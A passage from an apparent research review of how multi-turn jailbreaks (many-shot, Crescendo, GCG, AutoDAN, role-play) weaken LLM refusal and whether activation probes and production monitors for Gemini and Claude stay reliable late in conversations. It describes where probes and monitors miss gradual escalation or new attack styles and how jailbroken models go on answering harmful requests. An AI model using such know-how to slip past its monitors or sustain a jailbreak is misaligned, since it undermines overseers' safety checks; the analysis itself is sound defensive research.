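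After one example, the activations still lay among those of plain harmful requests. They moved towards the harmless side with each increase in the number of examples, and after 16 they formed a separate cluster there. The researchers plotted the activations on axes fitted to plain harmful and harmless requests, so the shift could reflect weaker refusal, a weaker harm signal or both. They also didn't compare the results with those for 16 harmless questions and answers, so length may account for part of the shift.

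This change was gradual, unlike the sudden drop under STAR. STAR introduces its role and softer wording at once, whereas a many-shot attack only adds more examples of the same kind. If complying affects how the model handles later requests mainly by giving it an example to imitate, a single phishing email should have a much smaller effect than 16 harmful answers.

Chen and colleagues explain the drift as a temporary form of fine-tuning, in which each example acts like a training step on harmful data. Their formula for the shift in the activation $Z(x)$ after $N$ examples is approximately

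$$\Delta Z(x) \approx -\frac{\eta}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \nabla_\theta Z(x)\,\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_i,$$

where $\mathcal{L}_i$ is the training loss on example $i$, $\theta$ stands for the model's weights and $\eta$ is the step size. The formula assumes from the start that context acts like a training step, so it can't prove that it does. It also divides by $N$. If every example pushes equally hard in the same direction, the total shift is the same for one example as for 16. To explain the observed drift, the step size would have to grow with the number of examples.

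### What a refusal does to later turns

Refusals also affect later turns. Wherever Li and colleagues inserted a refusal in a STAR conversation, the model complied less at the end. The effect was strongest when the refusal came late or replaced the opening scene. But replacing the opening scene also removes the original set-up, so the refusal may account for only part of the effect in that case.

Removing retries lowered the success rate by 19.7 points, which suggests the same thing. Without retries, the model's refusals stay in the conversation and influence its later replies. But the attacker also loses extra attempts, which would lower the success rate even if old refusals had no influence.

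Chen and colleagues put numbers on the effect of position. They added one harmful question and an explicit refusal to attacks on Llama-3.1-8B, and counted the percentage that still succeeded:

| Position of the refusal | Many-shot, HarmBench | Many-shot, AdvBench | Crescendo, HarmBench | Crescendo, AdvBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No refusal added | 63.5 | 74.8 | 77.0 | 86.2 |
| Start of the conversation | 58.0 | 69.0 | 71.5 | 80.3 |
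| Middle of the conversation | 42.5 | 51.2 | 55.8 | 63.0 |
| After the final request | 4.2 | 4.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

A refusal at the start lowered success by only about six points, while one in the middle lowered it by about 21 to 24. The last row is a different kind of test, because the refusal comes between the user's request and the model's reply. Placing a refusal there barely changed how often the model refused harmless requests in a standard test, from 9.0% to 9.2%.

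Later text never changes the vectors of earlier tokens, so a refusal that comes after the harmful request can't move the request's activation back to the safe region, though Chen and colleagues say that the added refusal does this. It must act on the tokens that follow it, including those where the reply begins.

Users who retry a harmful request after a refusal normally leave the refusal in the conversation. STAR replaces the refusal and Crescendo deletes it, so the success rates of both attacks probably overstate how easily refusal weakens in an unedited chat.

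*Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (2026) reports that models which refused at first became much more likely to comply as an adversarial user persisted, in conversations of up to 101 turns. After 30 to 40 turns, about half or more of the user's messages were safe for much of the remaining conversation, but a smaller share of the replies were safe, and the replies became less safe near the end. The reply apparently depends on more than the latest message. But a message that looks safe alone may still be a request to continue something harmful, and the study measured replies, not activations.

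### Reasoning models

When a model reasons before it answers, its refusal signal can change considerably within one turn. *Chain-of-Thought Hijacking* (2025) measured the projection onto the refusal direction at the last input token and found that it fell as the reasoning grew longer. The fall was largest in late layers, and GPT-OSS-20B showed a similar pattern. For harmless requests, the projection barely changed. This suggests that long text can weaken refusal even with no earlier turns, so comparisons between turns should hold reasoning length constant.

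The strength of the signal also depends on where in the reasoning it is measured. *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (2026) compared reasoning that ended in a refusal with reasoning that ended in compliance. At each point, it measured the distance between the two groups' activations relative to the spread within each group. The groups were far apart at the first token of the reasoning, moved closer together in the middle and separated again towards the end. A reading from the middle of turn 2 could therefore look weaker than one from the start of turn 1 even if nothing had carried over.

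A projection may also miss part of what makes these models refuse. Yang and colleagues steered reasoning models to write compliant reasoning, then gave them that reasoning again without steering. They conclude that the written reasoning and the activations both contribute to refusal. If a conversation keeps earlier reasoning, any compliant reasoning in it could influence later turns as text, so researchers would need to test each turn with and without it.

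### Defences that watch every turn

A monitor in a real conversation has no plain version of the request to compare with. In STAR, it would measure only 0.13, 0.08 and −0.0081, which may look like values from a harmless chat, and would miss the drop from 2.35 to 0.13. This is a problem for defences that look for sudden changes, such as *NeuroFilter* (2026), a filter against privacy attacks that measures how far activations move from one turn to the next.

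Li and colleagues accept that a threshold on the refusal projection isn't enough. They propose looking for a steady fall in refusal together with a growing influence of the assigned role. They say harmless conversations don't show this combination, but report no test of that claim. Their evidence for the role's influence is unclear, because they describe the measure in one place as the similarity between the prompt and the reply, and in another as how well activations predict compliance.

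A probe trained on the steps of long tasks has produced better results. In *Agent MechSuits*, Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied agents built on Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B that operate a computer by typing commands. Before each command, a linear probe reads the last token and predicts whether the step will be harmful. The researchers labelled harmful commands as positive training examples and refusals during the same malicious tasks as negative ones, so the probe had to do more than detect a malicious goal.

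On tasks outside the training set, the probe was right 97.32% of the time on average. It predicted harmful commands one step ahead with up to 96.77% accuracy. The training examples left out the ambiguous preparatory steps of malicious tasks, which are probably the hardest to classify. When the probe raised an alarm, the system changed ten dimensions of the activations in one layer, and the average attack success rate fell by 72.63%. A separate language model judged the possible commands and chose the strength of the change, so the improvement didn't come from the activations alone.

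*The Assistant Axis* (2026) tracked a direction that represents the model's usual assistant persona, which is different from the refusal direction, through one conversation that continued after a jailbreak. After a role-play jailbreak in the first message, the projection onto this direction fell as Qwen began to answer unethical requests. Ordinary requests for explanations and instructions then brought it back to its normal range. When the researchers limited how far the activations could move from that range, the initial drop didn't occur, and the model refused the harmful requests or suggested ethical alternatives. The recovery suggests that a low projection can be temporary, but we can't tell from one conversation how often it recovers or whether refusal recovers too.

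## Can a probe trained on single prompts be trusted late in a conversation?

A probe trained on single prompts can't be trusted late in a conversation without further checks. Probes for truth and ethics have reversed within a few turns, and some probes trained on short texts fail on whole conversations. If the projection onto the probe's direction falls at turn 5, the model's assessment of the request may have changed, or the direction may no longer represent what it did in single prompts.

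*Refusing Everything Looks Safe* points out that if the harm signal is intact but the model no longer uses it, developers need to repair the link between the signal and refusal, whereas if the signal has degraded, they need more or better safety data.

Suppose a harmful request has a projection of 6 in a fresh conversation and a harmless one has a projection of 1. At turn 5, the harmful request reads 3. At least three different changes could produce that number:

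| Situation | Harmful request | Harmless request | Gap on the old direction | Gap on a direction refitted at turn 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh conversation | 6 | 1 | 5 | 5 |
| The model separates the two less | 3 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| All readings shift down | 3 | −2 | 5 | 5 |
| The separation moves to another direction | 3 | 1 | 2 | 5 |

Only the second row describes a weaker harm signal. A researcher who reads just the harmful request can't tell the last three rows apart.

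### Readings that reverse

*Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (Lampinen, Li and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) tests how a fixed direction behaves as a conversation gets longer. The experiments, mostly on Gemma 3 27B, used yes/no questions for which "yes" and "no" were equally often the factual answer. Some were generic questions about science or the model's identity, such as "Can sound travel through the vacuum of space?", and others were about the topic of a particular conversation.

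The researchers attached both possible answers to every question and recorded the activation at the answer token. They then trained a linear probe on the generic questions to tell factual answers from non-factual ones. If $\phi(q, a)$ is the probe's score for answer $a$ to question $q$, and $a^+$ and $a^-$ are the factual and non-factual answers, the margin over a set of questions $Q$ is

$$\text{margin} = \sum_{q_i \in Q} \left[\phi(q_i, a_i^+) - \phi(q_i, a_i^-)\right].$$

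If "no" scores 3 on the question about sound and "yes" scores −2, the question adds 5 to the margin. If the scores later become −1 and 2, the question adds −3, and the probe rates the false answer as more factual. A shift that affects both answers equally cancels out, so the third situation in the table doesn't change the margin. It could still change the result of a monitor that compares a single score with a threshold.

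The simplest test was a three-turn prompt. The user announces that it is "opposite day" and asks for reversed answers. Two examples of wrong answers follow. The margin shrank after the announcement and became negative after the examples. A probe for ethics, trained in the same way on ethical questions, reversed too.

The probe may have learned to detect the answer the model is expected to give, rather than the factual one. Training rewards chat models for factual answers, so the two usually match, but opposite day reverses which answer is expected. Lampinen and colleagues therefore trained a second probe that included opposite-day versions of the generic questions, so that it had to identify factual answers both with and without opposite day.

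They then replayed two conversations through Gemma. One was a published conversation about whether a language model is conscious. In the other, the model explains the spiritual power of chakras and ends up describing itself as a god. The second probe's readings for generic questions stayed roughly the same in both, but its readings for questions on the topic of each conversation reversed. Gemma's answers changed in a similar way, as these accuracy figures show:

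| Questions | No earlier conversation | After opposite day | After the consciousness conversation | After the chakras conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0% | 11.8% | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| Model identity | 90.0% | 26.7% | 86.7% | 63.3% |
| Consciousness | 86.4% | 45.5% | 36.4% | Not tested |
| Chakras | 77.8% | Not tested | Not tested | 0% |

The direction still sorted the generic questions correctly, so it can't have lost its meaning altogether. But the positions of particular statements along it changed. The probe may therefore be accurately measuring something narrower than truth, such as what would count as true in the model's current role.

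The researchers favour this role-play explanation, and several of the other results fit it. When they replayed a debate in which two copies of a model argued over whether they were conscious, the readings switched with the side that was speaking. After the chakras conversation, they added one exchange in which the model criticised its earlier answers, and the readings moved partway back towards the facts. The generic margin also shrank, although Gemma still answered 94.8% of the generic questions correctly. A probe reading can therefore change with almost no change in behaviour.

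When the researchers held the consciousness conversation with Gemma itself, the topic readings reversed much as they had in the replay, so who wrote the conversation made little difference. Whether the content was framed as fiction mattered more. The readings hardly changed after the model appeared to write a science-fiction story about a civilisation inside the sun. A story about a language model becoming conscious changed them more, but far less than the conversations had. A role-play jailbreak might therefore affect a probe more than the same content presented openly as fiction.

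The effect of steering also depended on the conversation. The researchers fitted a direction just before the answer, where it could still influence what Gemma said. Adding this direction made Gemma more inclined to answer "yes" when there was no earlier conversation. After the chakras conversation, it made Gemma more inclined to answer "no" to questions about chakras, but after the consciousness conversation, it still made Gemma more inclined to answer "yes".

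Lampinen and colleagues did not test harmful requests or the refusal direction, and they tested ethics only with opposite day. They used only a few conversations and took their main readings after the answer, whereas researchers usually measure harmfulness at the end of the user's message. The effect was somewhat weaker in the 12-billion-parameter Gemma and nearly absent in the 4-billion one, while Qwen3 14B was accurate enough only for the opposite-day test.

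If harm readings behave the same way, a single-prompt probe should be least reliable for requests on the jailbreak's topic. After the phishing email, it would be less reliable for a follow-up about fraud than for the question about forging a prescription. But opposite day changed the generic readings too, because its instruction applied to every question. A jailbreak that sets a general rule, such as adopting a persona that answers anything, might also affect readings for unrelated requests.

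### One sentence can move a moral reading

Such a change can happen without a long conversation. Kozlowski, Mintz and Lee (2026), in *Persona Perspectives*, trained truth and morality probes on Llama-3.1-8B without a system prompt, then told the model in one sentence to respond as an American liberal Democrat or a conservative Republican. The probes mostly stayed accurate on uncontroversial statements, with the largest drop, from 97% to 88%, in one truth probe under the conservative persona.

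The probes gave very different readings on disputed moral questions under the liberal and conservative personas. For actions that conservatives usually endorse, the median probability of "acceptable" was 3–21% under the liberal persona and 67–97% under the conservative one, depending on the type of probe. The probes were identical in both conditions, so the model's activations for the same statements must have differed.

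The relations between concepts in the model also changed. Without a persona, how "liberal" a word's activation was barely correlated with how "good" it was (0.02). The correlation was 0.75 under the liberal persona and negative under the conservative one. When two directions were more closely aligned under one persona than another, steering along one tended to affect judgements on the other more under that persona (correlation 0.69). These changes therefore seem to affect what the model says.

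This is a concern for harm probes because many jailbreaks assign the model a role. But the study didn't include a criminal or unrestricted persona, and a model can adopt a political viewpoint without losing any of its safety training. The study does suggest that a probe can pass a check on clear-cut cases and still give unstable readings on borderline requests.

### Probes that learn the attack or the wording

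A probe can also fail because the late turn contains a kind of attack missing from its training data. In *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?*, Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2025) collected 10,800 jailbreak attempts by applying 35 attack methods to 300 harmful requests (the total presumably includes the 300 plain requests). For each of five open models, they trained probes on the last token of the prompt to predict whether an attempt would succeed.

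When the test set contained the same attack methods as the training set, probe accuracy was above 80% in three models and at least 70% in the other two. The researchers then took the ten most successful methods, left each one out of training in turn, and tested the probes on the omitted method. Average accuracy was typically below 70%, and many probes did worse than guessing. The exception was Ministral 8B, where probes transferred consistently better.

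Kirch and colleagues conclude that different attacks work through different features of the prompt. The probes' failure on new attack methods may partly have a simpler cause. Some methods succeeded on a few percent of requests and others on more than 90%, so a probe could predict success partly by recognising the method, which wouldn't work for a method it hadn't seen. The researchers' interventions do show that the probes picked up something the models use. Using non-linear probes to guide changes to the activations nearly doubled the rate of harmful answers, and the reverse changes lowered it about as much as safety fine-tuning did. Linear probes had smaller and less reliable effects.

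These probes predicted success, not harmfulness. *False Sense of Security* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) reports a related weakness in probes for harmful requests. Its probes were more than 98% accurate on data like their training data. But a probe on Llama-3.1-8B that scored 99.5% on familiar requests recognised only 29.0% of the harmful requests in HarmBench, a standard collection. A simple classifier that counted words and short phrases, without using the model, was usually more than 95% accurate on the familiar data.

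The researchers tested what the probes had learned by replacing the harmful content of requests while keeping the sentence structure, so that a question about making a bomb became one about making bread. A Llama probe trained on AdvBench, another collection of harmful requests, correctly classified only 20.6% of these rewritten requests as harmless. When the researchers also changed the phrasing, accuracy rose to 96.0%. The probe had mostly learned the wording of the harmful training requests.

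A probe can likewise get a high AUROC on familiar data by relying on wording. The model may still represent harm, since Wang and colleagues worked mainly in the last layer, which may not be the best place to read it. Matched pairs like those of Park and colleagues reduce the problem for single prompts but don't show that the probe will work at turn 5.

*Why2Speak* (2026) directly tests whether a probe trained on short texts works on full conversations, using models' decisions about whether to intervene in group discussions. A probe trained on three-line versions of the discussions performed near chance on the complete ones. Repeating the analysis on the complete discussions made the decision readable from the activations again, especially after the model had reasoned. The activations therefore still contained the information, but in a form that the original probe could not detect.

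### Probes in Gemini and Claude

Google DeepMind and Anthropic have both published tests of probes built to protect commercial models. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes for Gemini 2.5 Flash that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The tests included synthetic conversations that start innocently and become malicious over several turns, and harmless conversations about security that develop in a similar way. A separate test used long prompts that surrounded a request with computer code, often more than 900,000 tokens of it.

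| Detector | Long attacks missed | Multi-turn attacks missed | False alarms on harmless conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, averaged over tokens | 99.13% | 63.32% | 8.20% |
| Attention probe | 87.88% | 35.91% | 3.28% |
| Attention probe, also trained on long prompts | 1.34% | 29.34% | 4.92% |
| Attention probe with a sliding window | 3.03% | 26.25% | 11.48% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, asked to classify the text | 6.06% | 13.51% | 19.67% |

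An attention probe learns how much weight to give each token. Training it on long prompts nearly eliminated missed long attacks but helped only a little with multi-turn ones. It also took 22 times the resources of training on short prompts. The training data for all these probes already included multi-turn conversations. Gradual escalation is therefore a different problem from length.

The sliding-window probe avoided the extra training by changing how it combined tokens. A probe that averages over a whole prompt can miss a short harmful request among hundreds of thousands of harmless tokens. The sliding-window probe averages over ten tokens at a time and keeps the highest result. One simple probe of this general type missed only 5.41% of multi-turn attacks but raised false alarms on 75.41% of the harmless conversations. The false-alarm rates are all consistent with a test set of 61 harmless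 conversations, in which case the rise from 3.28% to 4.92% is one more false alarm.

Anthropic trained its probe on whole exchanges between user and model. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, used it to look for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. An exchange has one label, "harmful" or "harmless", even if it begins innocently, so ordinary training would teach the probe to be suspicious of innocent openings. The researchers therefore averaged the probe's score over 16 tokens at a time and weighted the error at token $t$ by

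$$w_t = \frac{\exp(\bar{z}_t/\tau)}{\sum_{t'} \exp(\bar{z}_{t'}/\tau)},$$

where $\bar{z}_t$ is the averaged score and $\tau$ controls how sharply the weights differ. With $\tau = 1$ and just two positions scoring −3 and 3, the first gets about 0.25% of the weight. The probe can then treat the opening as harmless and still learn from the harmful part. Removing either the averaging or the weighting made it miss more attacks.

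In a trial on real Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic in December 2025, the probe passed about 5.5% of traffic to a larger classifier, and the combined system flagged 0.05% of queries. People paid to attack the system found one serious vulnerability in about 198,000 attempts. These figures are strong evidence that the system works as a defence. They are weaker evidence that it works late in a conversation, because Cunningham and colleagues don't break the results down by number of turns, and when comparing probes they cut the recorded jailbreaks to 20,000 tokens.

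Training the probe on conversations also changes what its readings mean. A researcher who wants to know whether a jailbreak has weakened the original harm signal needs to keep the probe trained on single prompts as a fixed reference.

### Checking a reading at a later turn

A later reading should first be compared with one taken after a harmless history of the same length, because length alone can change refusal greatly. In *When Refusals Fail*, Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues (2025) added random text to harmful tasks for AI agents. At 200,000 tokens, GPT-4.1-nano's refusal rate rose from about 5% to about 40%. Grok 4 Fast's fell from about 80% to about 10% according to the abstract, or by half according to the results section. Both models also became much worse at harmless tasks, so some of these changes may have little to do with safety.

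Probe readings also drift in much shorter chats. *Don't Ask* (Martorell and Bianchi, 2026) tracked probes for four states, including wellbeing and focus, through 100 ten-turn conversations with each of eight models. Between the first and last turns, 28 of the 32 readings (four per model) changed significantly. The largest change appeared to come between turns 1 and 2, where the readings of the single-turn probes used on Crescendo conversations also usually fell most sharply.

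To separate the jailbreak's effect from this kind of drift, a researcher can take four readings. Let $J$ be the jailbreak history, $B$ a harmless history of equal length, and $p$ the projection of a later request. The effect specific to harmful requests is

$$D = \left[p(\text{harmful} \mid J) - p(\text{harmful} \mid B)\right] - \left[p(\text{harmless} \mid J) - p(\text{harmless} \mid B)\right].$$

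Suppose the question about prescriptions scores 6.0 in a fresh conversation, 4.5 after a harmless chat and 3.5 after the phishing email. The harmless chat accounts for 1.5 of the 2.5 drop. If a harmless question scores 0.5 after the chat and 0.2 after the email, a general shift accounts for another 0.3, leaving $D = -0.7$. *When Context Changes* (2026) offers a fallback for histories that differ in length. It fits probe score against the logarithm of prompt length, then compares the residuals.

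The probe also has to work at the turn where the researcher uses it. A simple check is to place matched pairs of known harmful and harmless requests at turn 5 and see whether the probe still separates them and whether its threshold still falls between them. Martorell and Bianchi did something similar. At 100 points in their conversations, they told models to answer in, for example, the happiest way possible, then deleted the instruction and scored the new replies. The scores moved in the right direction for all 32 combinations of model and state.

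Fitting a new direction at every turn shows whether the old one has rotated. *Seeing the Forest for the Trees* (2026) did this for agreement in group discussions and found that the directions became more alike as the discussion went on. If harmfulness behaves similarly, a direction fitted on the first turn could work especially poorly on later turns.

Asking the model about the request as a check can itself shift the probe readings. Martorell and Bianchi found that a rating question moved their readings by a median of 3.1 standard deviations, and a question about the length of the last reply moved them just as far. Zhao and colleagues' inversion test question, which asks whether a request could cause harm, should therefore be put to the model in a separate copy of the conversation, after the probe reading is taken.

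Finally, the researcher needs to intervene at the same turn. *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* found that a probe can read a decision from activations even when steering along the corresponding direction barely changes that decision. Intervening in a fresh conversation isn't a substitute, because the chakras conversation reversed the effect of steering. The comparison should include random directions of equal length. Martorell and Bianchi tried 20 of them in two small models, and only four of the eight probe directions had a larger effect than every random one. If adding the refusal direction at turn 5 restores refusal about as well as it does in a fresh conversation, and adding random directions doesn't, then a low projection at turn 5 is good evidence that refusal has weakened.

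## Does the weakened refusal carry over to an unrelated request?

No published study appears to have measured the refusal or harm signal on an unrelated request after a confirmed jailbreak. It is therefore unknown whether the question about forging a prescription gets its normal refusal projection after the phishing email. Behavioural studies suggest that some weakening carries over, but that the effect is often small once the subject changes.

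### Unrelated questions after an attack

Yang, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Many-Turn Jailbreaking*, came closest to testing this directly. They attacked a model with one harmful question in the first turn, then asked a different harmful question in plain words. They used each of the 320 test questions in *HarmBench* (2024) as a first question and paired it with ten unrelated second questions, making 3,200 pairs for every model and attack. They tested 14 open models and Claude 3 Sonnet, all from 2023 and 2024.

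After attacks with GCG, which appends an adversarial suffix, Llama 3 8B gave harmful answers to 10.47% of the unrelated questions. Zephyr 7B, whose developers did not train it to avoid harmful answers, gave them to 66.38%. Yang and colleagues suggest that one successful jailbreak might lead a model to answer any later question.

The percentages alone can't support that, because the study doesn't report how often the same models answer these questions with no history. *HarmBench* does report this, and Zephyr answered 67.8% of the test questions when asked plainly in a fresh conversation, slightly more than after the attacks. Thirteen open models, not including Llama 3, appear in both studies, and eight of them answered fewer questions after a GCG attack than with no history.

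This comparison is approximate because the two groups may have used different model versions or settings. The missing history probably matters less, since one harmless turn rarely removed the refusal signal in Kwon and colleagues' test.

### Successful and failed attacks

The 10.47% figure for Llama 3 8B also includes questions asked after the attack had failed. GCG worked on only 16.25% of the first questions, so about five in six of the second questions followed a failed attack.

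In a separate table, the success rate of second questions after failed attacks was 7.13% for Llama 3 8B. Yang and colleagues present these cases as a further danger of asking several questions. But if the first attack failed, a jailbroken state can't explain the second answer. The model may have been willing to answer that question anyway.

The percentages in this table of failed attacks must be shares of the second questions asked after a failure, although the researchers don't say so. The AutoDAN attack on Claude 3 Sonnet worked on one of 320 first questions, and the model answered 82 of all 3,200 second questions, or 2.56%. The table gives 2.57%, which is 82 of the 3,190 second questions that followed a failure.

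That makes it possible to calculate the rate after successful attacks. If $s$ is the share of first attacks that worked, $a$ the success rate of second questions after a successful attack and $b$ the rate after a failed one, then

$$\text{overall rate} = s\,a + (1 - s)\,b.$$

For Llama 3 8B, 10.47 = 0.1625$a$ + 0.8375 × 7.13, so $a$ is about 28%. The table gives the same calculation for other models attacked with GCG, and the rates for related follow-up questions. All numbers are percentages of questions answered.

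| Model | Plain question, no history | Unrelated, after a failed attack | Unrelated, after a successful attack | Related, after a successful attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 1 | 2 | 10 | 25 |
| Llama 3 8B | Not tested | 7 | 28 | 25 |
| Vicuna 7B | 24 | 7 | 23 | 75 |
| Qwen 7B | 13 | 4 | 19 | 67 |
| Mistral 7B | 46 | 12 | 54 | 59 |
| Zephyr 7B | 68 | 25 | 85 | 77 |

After a successful attack, 10 of the 13 shared models answered more unrelated questions than they did with no history, while 12 of the 13 answered fewer after a failed attack. Averaging over all attacks hides both effects. In Vicuna 7B, a successful attack left the model about as likely to answer as it was in a fresh conversation, so the whole gap between successes and failures comes from the failures.

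The low compliance rates after failed jailbreaks fit the experiments in which researchers inserted a refusal into a conversation and the model then complied less. Because of these low rates, comparing successes with failures exaggerates how much a jailbreak weakens refusal. For Zephyr, compliance is 60 points higher after a success than after a failure, but only 17 points higher than for a plain question.

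A "failed" attack doesn't always end in a refusal, however. Eighty of the 320 questions ask for copyrighted text, and *HarmBench* counts an answer to these as a success only if it reproduces the real text. If a model tried to write out a song but got the words wrong, the attack would count as a failure. So some of the second answers after failed attacks may have come from a model that had complied with the first request.

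The comparison also assumes that the second questions were equally hard in both groups. They should have been if the researchers drew them at random. But the first questions differed, because the attack worked on some and not on others.

### Jailbreaks that give general instructions

The choice of attack made a large difference in some models. The same calculation gives about 49% for Vicuna 7B and 80% for Mistral 7B after a successful AutoDAN attack, compared with 23% and 54% after a successful GCG attack. In Llama 3 8B, the two attacks had about the same effect.

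AutoDAN's effect may have carried over more than GCG's because AutoDAN starts from jailbreak prompts written by people, which often tell the model how to behave in general. Such an instruction stays in the conversation and also applies to the next question, while a GCG suffix is optimised for a single request. This explanation would also fit the probe readings of Lampinen and colleagues, which changed on unrelated questions mainly under the general "opposite day" rule. Yang and colleagues did not test the explanation, though they could have done so by deleting the instruction from the history, keeping the harmful answer and asking the second question again.

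### Related and unrelated follow-ups

After successful attacks, related follow-ups succeeded far more often than unrelated ones in Vicuna and Qwen, but slightly less often in Llama 3 8B and Zephyr (last two columns of the table). Averaged over all the models, the rates after GCG attacks were 55.09% for related questions and 21.12% for unrelated ones. These averages aren't directly comparable, because Yang and colleagues asked related questions only after successful attacks but asked unrelated ones after failed attacks too.

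Another difference is that the unrelated questions were complete harmful requests. For the related ones, the researchers wrote 11 general questions for each of six styles of request, such as "tell me more" or a question about how a budget cut would affect the first step of a plan. These questions are harmless without the history, and the model can answer them by continuing its earlier reply. A high success rate on the related questions may therefore have little to do with how the model would treat a new harmful request.

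The two sets were also graded by different models. A *HarmBench* classifier graded the answers to unrelated questions, while Claude 3 Sonnet scored the answers to related ones from 1 to 5, with 3 or more counting as harmful. Claude's verdicts agreed fairly well with the researchers' on 100 examples (a Cohen's kappa of 0.74, where 1 is perfect agreement).

A further test continued the conversations for up to five turns. The success rate on Llama 2 7B was 3.75% in the second turn and 78.32% in the third. It is unclear whether the third questions were unrelated, because the table's caption names the set of related questions but describes the questions as irrelevant. If they were unrelated, this would be the study's strongest evidence of carry-over, since the model almost never answers such questions when asked plainly. The jump also suggests that the later turns include only conversations in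 which the model had already answered the second question, which would select those where the jailbreak was most likely to keep working.

Yang and colleagues also counted the questions that had failed as first-turn attacks but succeeded at least once as unrelated follow-ups. For GCG on Llama 3 8B, these made up 14.69% of the 320 questions. This share almost doubled in the two models where the researchers raised the number of follow-ups from 10 to 200.

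Repetition alone could produce much of that rise, even if refusal did not weaken. With 3,200 follow-ups drawn from 320 questions, each question comes up about ten times on average. If a model answers a question 5% of the time regardless of the earlier conversation, the chance that it answers at least once in ten independent tries is $1 - 0.95^{10}$, or about 40%.

### Persistence without a jailbreak

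The contrast between successful and failed attacks suggests that a model tends to repeat what it did last. *Old Habits Die Hard* (Simhi, Barez and colleagues, 2026) measured this tendency without jailbreaks in Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and GPT-OSS-20B. It gave the models sequences of questions from SORRY-Bench and Do-Not-Answer, two collections of harmful or sensitive requests, and recorded whether they refused each one.

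They describe each conversation as a Markov chain, a process in which the chance of the next state depends only on the present one. Here, the states are refusing (R) and complying (C). Counting how often each state follows the other gives four probabilities:

$$T = \begin{bmatrix} P(R \mid R) & P(C \mid R) \\ P(R \mid C) & P(C \mid C) \end{bmatrix}$$

The trace is the sum of the diagonal, which contains the probabilities of staying in the same state. Since $P(C \mid C) = 1 - P(R \mid C)$, it can also be written as

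$$\mathrm{Tr}(T) = 1 + P(R \mid R) - P(R \mid C).$$

Subtracting 1 from the trace therefore gives the refusal rate after a refusal minus the refusal rate after compliance. If the previous answer makes no difference, these rates are equal and the trace is 1.

On SORRY-Bench, the models refused 90% of questions that followed a refusal and 33% of those that followed a compliant answer, for a trace of 1.57. The trace on Do-Not-Answer was 1.59. Simhi and colleagues ran the same analysis on false answers and on sycophancy (agreeing with the user regardless of the facts) and got lower traces, between 1.12 and 1.33. They conclude that refusal carries over most strongly of the three behaviors.

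If the conversations were Markov chains, the effect of one answer would shrink by the same factor each turn. With a trace of 1.57, the factor is 0.57. The difference in refusal rate would be 57 percentage points in the first turn after the answer, 32 in the second and 19 in the third.

### How much of the persistence comes from the topic?

The researchers sorted the questions so that neighbours were similar, to imitate a coherent conversation. This raises the trace even if earlier turns have no effect on the model's answers. Suppose a model always refuses questions about fraud and always answers questions about rude jokes, regardless of what came before. Given five questions about fraud and then five about jokes, it refuses five times and then complies five times. Four of the five refusals are followed by another refusal, and all four compliant answers that have a successor are followed by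 another compliant answer, so the trace is 0.8 + 1.0 = 1.8.

Simhi and colleagues ran two further tests that help to separate the topic from the history. They shuffled the questions, so that neighbours were usually unrelated. They also compared replies to the same question after a refusal and after a compliant answer, using Llama-3.1-8B and a smaller set of 200 questions. The traces were:

| Test | SORRY-Bench | Do-Not-Answer |
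|---|---|---|
| Similar questions in sequence, three models | 1.57 | 1.59 |
| Shuffled questions, three models | 1.09 | 1.04 |
| Same question after either kind of answer, Llama-3.1-8B | 1.17 | 1.05 |

The values in the last row are sums of the published probabilities. Judging by the main results, the labels of those probabilities appear to be swapped, but this doesn't affect the sums.

When the question was held fixed, the previous answer changed the refusal rate by about 17 points in one collection and 5 in the other. The similarity of neighbouring questions therefore probably accounts for most of the 57 to 59 points in the main result, though the comparison is inexact because the main result is an average over three models. Refusal also no longer ranked first in this test, because the sums for sycophancy were higher, at about 1.20 and 1.13. The preceding question still varied, so its content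 may explain some of the remaining difference.

The shuffled conversations most closely resemble a change of subject from phishing to prescriptions. In them, the models refused the next question about 4 to 9 percentage points less often after a compliant answer than after a refusal. On SORRY-Bench, the variation between models was about as large as the effect, so the effect could plausibly be zero for some of them.

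Conversations that alternated between two topics gave results similar to the shuffled ones. The original pattern returned in turns where the previous question shared the topic but the question before that did not. Most of the persistence therefore depends on the previous turn being on a similar topic. Earlier turns had a much smaller influence.

Every conversation began with an example of the assistant refusing a harmful request, which could have made later refusals more likely. The researchers detected refusals by searching for phrases such as "don't" and "do not", so a helpful answer that warned the user not to do something could be counted as a refusal. They checked 900 replies by hand across all three behaviours and found that 6.5% were misclassified.

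The compliant answers in this study also differ from jailbroken ones because the model gave them to questions it would answer as asked, while a jailbroken model answers a question it normally refuses. A jailbroken answer might weaken later refusals more because it is a clearer example of harmful compliance, or less if the harmful text makes the model more cautious.

### Is refusing more persistent than complying?

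In the SORRY-Bench conversations with similar neighbours, a previous compliant answer changed the models' behaviour more than a previous refusal did. The models refused 73% of the questions overall and 90% of those that followed a refusal, an increase of 17 points. They complied with 27% of the questions overall and 67% of those that followed a compliant answer, an increase of 40 points.

In a two-state chain, both increases depend on the difference between the refusal rate after a refusal and the rate after a compliant answer. This difference, $\lambda$, equals the trace of the transition matrix minus 1. If $\pi$ is the overall refusal rate, a refusal raises the refusal rate by $\lambda(1 - \pi)$ and a compliant answer raises the compliance rate by $\lambda\pi$. With $\lambda$ = 0.57 and $\pi$ = 0.73, that gives 15 and 42 points, close to the observed 17 and 40. The rarer state always shows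 the larger increase, so the larger number for compliance doesn't mean that complying is more persistent. We can't tell from these data whether compliance weakens refusal more than refusal strengthens it.

Measuring that asymmetry requires a baseline with no previous answer. The first column of the earlier table gives one for the attacks. The result depends on the model. Llama 2 7B refuses almost everything when asked plainly, so a failed attack had little room to make it refuse more, while a successful one raised its answer rate from about 1% to 10%. In Vicuna 7B, a failed attack lowered the answer rate by about 17 percentage points, and a successful one barely changed it.

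### The angle between refusing and complying

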